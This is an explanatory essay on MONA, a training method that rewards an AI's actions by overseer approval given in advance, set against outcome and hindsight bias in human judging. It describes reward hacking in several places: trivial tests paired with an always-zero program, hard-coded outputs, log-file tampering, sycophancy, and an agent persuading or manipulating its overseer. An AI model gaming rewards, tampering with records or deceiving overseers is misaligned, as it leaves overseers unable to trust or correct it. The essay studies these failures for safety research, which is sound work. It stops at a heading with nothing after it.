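# Does rewarding foresight instead of outcomes bring human judging errors into AI training?

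## How an AI can be rewarded for plans that look good in advance

Some proposed methods for training AI systems reward an action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, before anyone knows how it turned out. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI model. The most fully developed version is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). An AI trained this way should learn only long-range plans whose merit the overseer can see in advance, which is meant to keep it from learning dangerous ones. How well this works depends on how well overseers judge plans in advance and how easily an AI can make a poor plan look good.

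### Reward and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called an agent, attempts a task. A reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score may come from a program that checks the answer, from people's ratings, or from a reward model, a second AI that scores attempts in place of people.

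A reward, however it is produced, only stands in for what the designer wants, so a model can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a mostly harmless case from OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers without them, so models in training learned to mention them. Their answers were then used to train newer models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

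This is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. It is common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have documented it in recent frontier models and that some cases have caused incidents outside the laboratory.

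Each goblin appeared in a single answer that received one score. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, in which the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. For them, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a turn of dialogue or a single web request would count. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and the high total reward depends on at least two of those steps in combination. For example, the agent might tamper early on with the instrument that measures a later step. Each step can look innocent alone, and a long enough series of steps can lead to situations that no human has experience judging.

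### The MONA objective

Multi-step hacks arise from the way ordinary reinforcement learning treats time. It credits an action with the reward the action earns now, and also with the rewards it makes possible later. At each step $i$, training looks for the policy that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

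Here $s_i$ is the state, or situation, the agent faces at step $i$. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, so $\pi(s_i)$ is the action it takes in that state, and $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$ is the reward for taking it. The sum adds up the rewards from all later steps $j$, up to the last step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Since nobody knows the later states in advance, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}$ averages over what the policy would go on to do ($\pi$) and how the environment would respond ($\tau$). The argmax picks the policy that makes the whole bracket as large as possible.

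MONA deletes the sum and puts a judgment in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is the same as $r$ above. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Both are for step $i$, so later rewards don't affect how training reinforces the action at that step. This makes the optimization myopic, and any foresight has to come from the approval.

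In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as a choice between two sources of foresight. Ordinary training gets its foresight from optimization, which works backwards from later rewards and can arrive at plans that nobody foresaw. Under MONA, foresight comes only from the overseer who sets the reward, so the agent has a reason to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

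Rewarding foresight can keep an agent from learning good plans that look bad in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, Move 37, that first looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent under MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it. One of them, David Lindner, defended this tradeoff in an interview with the podcast host Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner said he often reads a research proposal and recognises a great idea that he would never have had himself, and that an agent trained on that kind of recognition could outdo its overseer by a lot. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example less damaging than it sounds, because the commentators found Move 37 strange but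 did not dismiss it once they saw it. Both remarks assume that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. That is plausible for research proposals and Go moves, which an expert has time to study, but less obviously true of plans whose effects depend on how other people respond.

### A coding agent, step by step

In one of the paper's test environments, a language model reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then writes a program to solve the problem. This setup represents future tasks for which developers have no independent measure of success and must rely on the AI to help define one.

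A second language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct. Its instructions do not mention whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program gets a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Suppose a program must count certain items in a list. Lindner's example of a hack is a test that checks whether the program returns zero for an empty list, followed by a program that always returns zero. The test is correct and the program passes it, but the program is useless.

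In an invented example, thorough tests score 0.9 and the agent's honest program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests score only 0.8, but the program passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary training (with no discounting) reinforces trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8 at the first step, so it reinforces thorough tests.

| Step | Score the agent receives | What ordinary training reinforces | What MONA reinforces |
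|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Validity and correctness of the tests | Tests that score well and are also easy to pass later | Tests that score well now |
| Writing the program | Share of the agent's own tests passed, minus a length penalty | Programs that pass | Programs that pass |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same scores and differ only in whether the program's score is also used to reward the tests. The score for the tests serves as the approval, because tests matter only for the program that follows. In the real experiment, ordinary training produced the hack and MONA did not.

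Filan argued that if trivial tests scored exactly as well as thorough ones, MONA would not push the model towards either, and the result would depend on what the model happened to write first. Lindner agreed, though he expected the model's habits to favour normal tests. He also thought that the scoring model slightly favours comprehensive tests despite its instructions, which he considered realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests odd. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's main attraction is therefore that the overseer does not have to detect the hack, but it does have to rate preparation for the hack slightly below honest work. Even a faint preference can be enough, so an overseer that slightly favoured the preparation would train the agent in the wrong direction just as steadily.

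The agent can also hack the program-writing step by hard-coding the output for every test input instead of writing a general solution. This sometimes happened, and the length penalty was meant to discourage it. MONA doesn't protect against this hack, because all of it happens within one step. The usual advice is therefore to make steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner suggested that a research agent might work for an hour before someone asks whether its approach is sound, whereas ordinary training would let it run for a day and score the final product.

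### Why approval must not wait for results

Farquhar and colleagues require that the overseer's approval depend on whether a plan seems good, not on what it went on to cause. Suppose the overseer in the coding example ran the finished program on the tests before rating them. Trivial tests would look excellent, since the program passes every one, and the later reward would reach the earlier step through the overseer's rating. When Farquhar and colleagues tried approval that drew on simulated completions of a task, multi-step hacking came back.

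The overseer can put as much effort as it likes into judging an action, as long as it doesn't look at the results. It can ask another model for an assessment or spend weeks researching the likely consequences. It can also ask the agent to explain why the action is a good idea, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that this makes single-step hacking more likely, since the agent can also use the explanation to persuade the overseer.

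The MONA paper formally analyzes which quantities an agent could gain by controlling. For an ordinary agent, these include every later state and reward, while for an agent under MONA they include only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to act now to make a future overseer easier to fool, but it still has an incentive to make the present overseer believe that its current action will lead to good results.

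The analysis covers incentives from training, but an agent can misbehave without such an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues mention two ways this might happen. The actions that look best to the overseer at each step could together lead to a disastrous hack. Or a model might reason its way to its own goals and take an action that commits its later self to them, even though training never rewarded this.

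### Where the idea came from, and whether anyone uses it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action best serves its goal, whether or not anyone would endorse it. Farquhar and colleagues cite the proposal as having a similar conceptual aim to their own work, in which they turned that aim into a definite objective and tested it.

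MONA also resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in making a chatbot. This stage trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. It usually optimizes one reply at a time and ignores the rest of the conversation, so Lindner told Filan that it is "kind of MONA already". MONA extends the approach to agents that act over many steps and requires the ratings to account for an action's likely later effects. Chatbots trained on human ratings tend towards sycophancy, telling people what they would like to hear, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix this because a flattering reply is a single-step hack. Process supervision, a separate technique, also scores each step. However, as people now use the term, training still maximizes the sum of those scores, which leaves the incentive for multi-step hacking in place.

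In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day. They thought those systems posed limited risks and most hacks could still be detected and fixed, so developers should improve their monitoring first. They intended MONA for later systems far more capable than humans. Part of that reasoning is now out of date. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an undated essay, describes models that reason about how graders will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose, often in several steps.

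Even so, no developer appears to have reported training a released model with MONA as of December 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) is a review by DeepMind's safety team of two years of its own work. It names several monitoring tools that the team helped put into Google's products and internal systems, and presents MONA as an alternative strategy the team explored. Most of the MONA paper's core authors had by then moved to other projects. Outside DeepMind, Heath (2026) rebuilt the simplest of the original environments, a small grid world, for a short pilot with imperfect overseers, reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Evidence about MONA is therefore thin, and much of what anyone can say about advance approval has to come from research on human judgment.

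### Two biases that need a known result

Knowing how a decision turned out can bias people's judgment of it in two ways. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turned out well, even though the judge knows everything the decider knew. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely a known result looked beforehand.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old log files to free disk space. A reviewer who would call the deletion sensible if nobody ever asked for the files may call it reckless if an auditor asks for them the next morning, which is outcome bias. The reviewer may also say that anyone could have seen the request coming, which is hindsight bias.

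Both errors require the judge to know the result. An overseer who scores the deletion before the auditor writes cannot mark it down because of the auditor's letter. Advance approval therefore avoids both biases with respect to that particular result, which seems to be an advantage.

However, an outcome reward doesn't have to involve a human judge. A script can count how many tests a program passed, and hindsight can't bias the count. Every approval reward, by contrast, depends on the judgment of a person or a model. An overseer who judges a plan before the auditor's letter arrives may still underestimate the chance that an auditor exists, trust a fluent explanation too much, or prefer plans that resemble familiar ones. It therefore matters which errors replace the two that approval removes, and whether they are worse.

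Outcome bias and hindsight bias may also affect ratings given in advance. Answering readers under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah expected overseers to see the history of a task so far. For agents that operate a computer, he would also show overseers the immediate effect of the action, to prevent silly mistakes. An overseer judging the twentieth step would then know how the first nineteen went, and might rate a proposal more highly because the agent had been lucky. People also judge which plans work from results they remember, and they may remember those results as more predictable than they were. If the overseer is a model, it may have learned from ratings by people who already knew the outcome.

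## What theory says about errors in advance approval and in outcome rewards

Approval and outcome rewards both measure a plan's worth with some error. Luck can make a bad plan look good, but it varies from one result to the next, so its effects cancel out as results accumulate. An overseer who favors confident writing will keep overrating confidently written plans, and adding judgments from colleagues who share that bias won't cancel out the error.

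### Noise and shared bias in numbers

Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans. Each plan has a true worth that nobody can observe directly. Worth follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so roughly one plan in six is worth more than 1. Each plan also has a persuasiveness, which follows the same distribution and is independent of worth. The overseer cannot separate the two, so a plan's approval is their sum.

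Someone who could see each plan's worth directly would pick a plan worth 2.51 on average, the expected maximum of 100 draws from that curve. The overseer picks the plan with the highest approval, which averages 3.55. Worth and persuasiveness contribute equally to that score, so the chosen plan is worth about 1.77, half its approval score. That is still far better than a random pick.

Now let the overseer wait for results instead. A result is the plan's worth plus luck, and luck here has a standard deviation of 3. In general, when a signal equals worth plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top-scoring plan has an average worth of

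$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^{2}}}$$

Approval has $\sigma=1$, which gives the average worth of 1.77 above. A single result has $\sigma=3$, which gives 0.79, less than half as much. But averaging $n$ results divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so nine results match approval, and 100 results lower $\sigma$ to 0.3 and raise the average worth to 2.40.

Adding overseers with the same weakness changes nothing, because they all report the same sum. If each overseer also made an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, a single overseer would pick plans worth 1.45 on average. Combining the scores of 100 overseers would bring that average back up to 1.77, but adding more overseers would not raise it further.

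Reinforcement learning does much of this averaging by itself, because it adjusts the agent over thousands of attempts. Noise in an outcome reward therefore mostly increases the amount of data needed, whereas a shared bias pushes the agent the same way on every attempt until the agent has learned it. The averaging needs many outcomes, which a coding agent can get by running a program 100 times in a morning. Outcomes are much scarcer for a decision like a merger, which a company cannot repeat to find out whether it was wise.

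### When the AI works on the signal

In the example so far, the AI has not tried to influence its score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Heath cites a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The example is regressional, because choosing the plan with the highest score selects partly for error in the score. This form is fairly mild, since the average worth of the top plan still rises, from 1.77 to 2.72, when there are 10,000 plans to choose from instead of 100.

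The problem gets worse when the AI can raise its score through something that doesn't affect a plan's worth. Suppose it learns to write some plans up far more persuasively than others, so that persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 3. The top plan is then worth 0.79 on average, the same as with a single noisy outcome, and adding overseers doesn't help. Or suppose the AI can give up one unit of worth for two units of persuasiveness by spending its time on the pitch instead of the analysis. Each such trade raises approval by 1, so training favours as many of them as the AI can find, and the plans get worse as approval rises.

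Outcome measures fail differently, because carrying out a plan can corrupt the record. Suppose one plan in the 100 includes a step that adds 10 to every recorded result, perhaps by editing a log file. An overseer who goes by a single noisy result picks this plan roughly three times in four. One who averages 100 results picks it practically every time, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes puts another plan ahead. The plan's average worth is 0, so choosing it is no better on average than picking at random.

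| What the overseer goes by | Average worth of the top-scoring plan |
|---|---|
| True worth (unavailable in practice) | 2.51 |
| Approval from one overseer, or from 100 with the same weakness | 1.77 |
| One outcome | 0.79 |
| Average of nine outcomes | 1.77 |
| Average of 100 outcomes | 2.40 |
| Approval, when persuasiveness varies three times as much | 0.79 |
| Average of 100 outcomes, when one plan tampers with the record | About 0 |

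An overseer who scores plans in advance has no reason to give extra credit for editing a log file, so tampering leaves approval at 1.77. Persuasive writing does not change an accurate count of results. Which signal is better therefore depends on whether the AI can more easily fool the overseer or corrupt the record.

### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

In the example, an overseer who has already formed a judgment can also learn a little from a single noisy result. The best mixture gives approval 90% of the weight and the result 10%, which raises the average worth from 1.77 to 1.82. If the result gets more than 20%, the overseer would do better to ignore it, and at equal weights the average worth falls to 1.34. People who judge decisions by their results are therefore sometimes right to do so, but they can easily give results too much weight.

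In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) sort information by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew when deciding. Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, which in their cases is the outcome. Joint Information is what both know.

If a patient dies during heart surgery and the judge knows little else about the case, the death counts somewhat against the decision to operate. It is a clue to Actor Information, because the physician may have seen warning signs that the judge has not. When the judge knows only the outcome, Baron and Hershey think it is reasonable to suspect at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions.

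Now suppose the judge knows exactly what the physician knew. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. The patient's death is no longer evidence about the decision, because the judge already knows about the 8% risk. A judge who still marks the decision down because of it shows outcome bias. Hindsight bias would instead make the judge feel that the risk must have looked higher than 8%. Baron and Hershey state the probabilities in their cases so that doubt about the odds cannot explain any remaining effect of the outcome.

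They also accept that people can learn from results. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns what share are red and can bet better next time. Drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back adds no information, because the share is already known. Learning this way requires a series of similar decisions and cannot justify judging a single decision by its result.

Researchers continued to disagree about how much weight a bad result deserves. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that studies of people judging by outcomes had not shown that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring a cause because its usual effect has appeared. Such inferences can be sound as a matter of probability but are often weak. Suppose half of all decisions are bad,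 and that bad ones fail 60% of the time and good ones 40%. A failure then raises the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to only 60%.

In AI training, the agent is the actor and the overseer is the judge. An agent that has read a thousand files the overseer never opened has a lot of Actor Information, and its results can reveal what it knew. Baron and Hershey consider outcomes most useful when the actor knows much more than the judge, especially if the actor has a motive to deceive. Training on approval can give the agent that motive. Ignoring results therefore discards legitimate evidence when it is most useful, because MONA is meant for agents that are more capable than their overseers.

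The overseer could instead use past results to improve later forecasts, as with the unfamiliar deck. This is risky if the results come from the agent being trained. In the coding example, an overseer who noticed over many runs that trivial tests lead to high pass rates might start approving trivial tests. The forecast would be accurate, but approving trivial tests would bring back the hack that advance approval had prevented.

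### What Theorem 3.1 rules out

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to argue against using outcomes. The diagram shows a decision, the things it affects and the rewards that count towards it, with arrows from causes to effects. Their proof uses an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that an agent can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts.

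In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts towards the action $a_i$. For any later step $j$ the diagram contains the chain

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent can therefore gain by controlling every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the task. Under MONA only two chains end in a reward that counts:

$$a_i\to s_i\to r_i^{I}\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i\to s_i\to r_i^{A}$$

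Here $s_i$ has to mean the situation that the overseer scores, including the action's own effects. It follows directly that a MONA agent can gain from controlling only the current state, the instantaneous reward and the approval (Theorem 3.1).

The proof requires that the diagram have no arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$. If the overseer looks at the next state before giving approval, that arrow exists, and the agent again has a reason to control what happens next. The path from the action to the approval also remains, so the agent can still have an incentive to influence the approval through its choice of action. The theorem does not measure the strength of that incentive, which depends on how easily the action can mislead the overseer.

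The theorem also does not rule out hacks that an agent stumbles into by accident. Farquhar and colleagues show that a shorter horizon does not always mean less reward, using a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They still consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks found through search during training, because a bad plan that looks good for a long time is hard to find by luck.

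### What accurate approval would achieve

Two further theorems in the MONA paper describe approval without errors. Both use a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. If approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. If approval equals that state's value under a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next action according to the expert's value function instead of copying the expert's choice.

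Real approval has errors, but a standard argument shows that small errors do limited damage. If approval is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for any action, it can overrate a bad action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate a good one by $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step, or $2\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps. With errors of up to 0.1 and a task of 20 steps, it loses at most 4. The same bound holds for ordinary training when each step's reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't favour approval.

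The two methods behave differently when errors are rare and very large. For example, a sensor might read 100 points too high in one unusual situation. Ordinary training credits every earlier action that helps the agent reach that situation, so the agent learns to seek it from many steps away. A MONA agent exploits the fault only when it is already one action away, unless the overseer also approves of the steps that lead there. But an agent that can search for persuasive wording can also look for the actions where the overseer's error is largest, so a small average error offers little protection.

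### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, worry about the incentive that Theorem 3.1 leaves in place. They study an AI that advises a person, who then acts on the advice. The conversation leaves the person in some internal state $z^H$, which includes what they now believe about the world. A rating given at this point reflects the foresight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^{H}(\cdot\mid z^{H})}\big[EU(s,z^{H})\big]$$

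The term $EU(s,z^H)$ is the person's expected utility if the world is in state $s$ and they then act as someone in frame of mind $z^H$ would. Since the person doesn't know $s$, the formula averages over their beliefs, $b^H$. The AI's advice helped form those beliefs, so the AI can raise the rating by making the person more optimistic.

The hindsight value changes only the source of $s$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}(\cdot\mid z^{W})}\big[EU(s,z^{H})\big]$$

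The states now come from a world model, $P^W$, an AI that predicts what the world is like and how things would turn out. Its internal state $z^W$ need not contain the conversation, because developers can leave it out of the prompt. The advice still influences what the person decides to do, but it no longer affects the prediction of how that decision turns out.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and a chatbot falsely says a certain model has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the sales talk leaves the customer 90% sure, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.8, so an immediate rating rewards the lie over an honest answer that leads to no purchase. An accurate simulation of the purchase gives −1 and so rewards honesty. If the simulation wrongly put the chance of 8K resolution at 60%, the lie would still earn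 0.2, but more enthusiastic sales talk could not raise that figure.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach an ideal standard as the rater sees further into the future. If a rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can shift the comparison between two courses of action by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the limit is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, about 3.1 if they see ten and about 0.05 if they see fifty. The theorem assumes that the rater chooses the better option more reliably when the difference between the options is larger. It covers only consequences beyond the rater's view, so it offers no protection against consequences that look better than they are.

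The two papers agree on the weakness of advance approval. Theorem 3.1 lists the approval $r_i^A$ among the things a MONA agent still gains by controlling, and the belief $b^H$ describes in detail how an action can influence that approval. The papers disagree about whether the AI can also influence the results a judge would see.

In the television example, the chatbot cannot distort the simulated outcome by what it says. The set either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the simulation requires a record of what the customer bought but not of what the chatbot said. When an agent writes software or sends emails, its output directly causes the consequences. Any simulation of those consequences must therefore include the output, and the agent can learn to produce output that makes the simulated results look good. The argument for hindsight also requires a judge who can recognise a good result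 on seeing it, which is easy with a television and much harder with a strategy no human would have devised.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss the proposal but would rather treat sycophancy with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. They expect scalable oversight combined with advance approval to be safer for future superhuman systems than hindsight feedback, because hindsight feedback can reward multi-step hacks. Their experiment with simulated completions suggests this too. Liang and colleagues have the better argument when the AI gives advice about facts it cannot change, but their argument weakens as the AI gains more control over the results.

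### Six ways to construct approval

Approval can depend on results to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict how the overseer would finish the task, and ask whether the action helps | Rewards only actions that the overseer could build on | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
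| 2. Predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | Allows plans that the overseer can appreciate but not execute | The overseer may misjudge the plan or fall for a persuasive one |
| 3. Delegate the prediction to a prediction market or a research team | Allows plans that only better forecasters understand | The forecasters may predict the recorded reward instead of what the overseer wants |
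| 4. Have the overseer finish the task, in a simulator or for real, and use the result | Excludes hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| 5. Have the agent finish the task in a simulator, and use the result | Excludes hacks that rely on features the simulator lacks | Otherwise has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
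| 6. Have the agent finish the task for real, and use the final reward | Uses all the information in the outcome | Is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name |

Suppose a research agent proposes a mathematical technique that its overseer can understand but could not apply. Under the first construction, the technique gets little approval because the overseer would finish the project without it. Under the second, the overseer can reward the technique because the agent will be the one applying it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments with language models.

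If an overseer delegates forecasting to others, even an accurate forecast can do harm. In another of the paper's environments, an agent summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The designers want decisions that ignore nationality, but the recorded reward is higher for decisions that use it. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary's wording hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bet on it. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing about it. Better forecasters only help if the overseer asks them to predict the right quantity, and the recorded reward is the wrong one whenever an agent can hack it.

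The fourth construction is the first to use results, which adds the arrow that must be absent for Theorem 3.1 to apply. The method of Liang and colleagues is close to the fourth, since a simulated customer completes the story instead of the AI. The same danger applies in principle, because a chatbot could steer customers towards purchases that only look good in the simulation. In constructions further down the list, real consequences correct more of the overseer's mistakes but also give the agent more chances to tamper.

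Farquhar and colleagues left finding the best compromise on this range to future work. Heath began that work in a pilot that replaced exact approval with noisy, distorted and learned versions.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training gives up a great deal for no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to his objections. In that paper, Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo for the risk that a model could learn to optimize over long periods even if its training did not.

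Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job harder. When an agent sends an email, the overseer must decide at once how good it is, while ordinary training can score the email 0 and reward the agent later, when the reply shows whether it worked. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for who had won. To approve each move in advance, they would have had to understand the moves first, which Ngo thought would have set the program back by years or decades. Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a century to score an action, and that he would rather leave this to people than to an agent they cannot yet trust.

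Ngo also showed that any approval function has an equivalent reward function. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows, then ordinary training favours the same behaviour when it uses the reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Suppose there is no discounting, an action has an approval of 5, and the best action in the next state has an approval of 4. The equivalent reward is 5 − 4 = 1. Under ordinary training, the action is worth 1 now plus 4 later, which is also 5. An agent that thinks far ahead can therefore do well under either kind of training, so myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, a conclusion Shah agreed with.

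Ngo himself pointed out that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own training. If an agent can inflate its reward at certain moments, ordinary training teaches it to seek out those moments, while myopic training does not do so systematically. Much of the case for MONA depends on this exception. Ngo did not think it mattered much, because an agent was unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code, and one that altered it on purpose would already have dangerous aims. The deliberate cheating seen in recent frontier models fits his view that intentions matter more than chance discoveries, but it also makes it harder to assume that tampering will be rare.

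Ngo's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the whole book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may persuade the overseer to approve the first paragraph. A vaguer prediction would avoid this but might not be enough to train a capable agent. For example, an overseer who wants an AI to design a rocket must foresee months ahead which bolts it will need, and Ngo thought that engineering depends on exact details even more than persuasion does.

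Shah once suggested that the overseer could watch a whole task and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo replied that if a series of actions together deceived the overseer, they would all earn approval, just as in ordinary training. Five years later, the MONA paper ruled out this kind of approval.

Shah's main defence of approval was that small mistakes in it probably won't encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small mistakes in a reward function can. An agent rewarded for collecting berries may find that taking over the world yields the most berries, but an overseer who sees it trying will disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who can notice the attempt could just as well penalise it in the reward. Another participant, Alex Turner, thought it unlikely that many separate approvals would happen to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't separate,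 because the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to the same goal. If Ngo is right, errors in approval are like the shared bias in the worked example, and adding more judgments won't cancel them out.

This disagreement rested on another about how people judge actions. Shah thought that they mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. In his view, most people reject killing one person for organs that would save five, and they do so without adding up consequences. Ngo thought that an overseer would have to predict consequences if the agent had new strategies. Shah accepted that this was likely if the agent was more intelligent than the overseer, but he hoped to avoid that situation by strengthening the overseer, for instance through debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of a judge.

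## Experiments on judges who already know the result

Shah and Ngo cited no experiments when they argued about how people judge actions, although psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. Experimenters usually describe the same decision with different results and ask people to rate it. If the ratings differ, knowing the result has changed them.

### One operation, rated after success and after death

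In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Two of the cases described the heart operation with the 8% risk of death. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

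Every student rated both versions, spaced well apart. This probably made the effect look smaller, because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The gap averaged 0.70 across all seven matched pairs of cases. Students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. A gap of 0.48 remained when the patient made the choice instead of the physician, so students' suspicion that physicians had extra information cannot explain the whole effect.

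Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. An overseer who tries to ignore a result may therefore fail without noticing.

In another experiment, forty people rated choices about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. They knew that a fair roulette wheel settled every bet, so they had no reason to suspect that the decision-maker had inside information. In one set of cases, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

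| What he chose | How the gamble came out | Average rating of his choice |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | It would have paid $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | It would have paid nothing | 15.1 |

The man who took the $200 got the same amount either way, but people rated his choice higher when the gamble he rejected would have paid nothing. Across all the gambles, the result of the chosen option changed ratings by 9.9 points on average, and the result of the rejected option changed them by 5.0. An overseer who saw simulations of the plans an AI had rejected could be biased in the same way.

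Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws people's attention to the arguments that fit it. If a patient died in surgery, for example, the risk of death would seem a more important objection to operating. They tested this by asking people how important each argument was. The pattern appeared when a physician chose surgery but not when the patient did, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

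Their last experiment shows most clearly how outcome bias can reward the wrong behaviour. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on decision-making. Each imagined that another student was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one.

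Participants nevertheless trusted the student more after the poor switch, because both draws won. Of the 29 who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Few participants noticed that they had a valid reason to prefer the student who lost.

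### The 2023 replication

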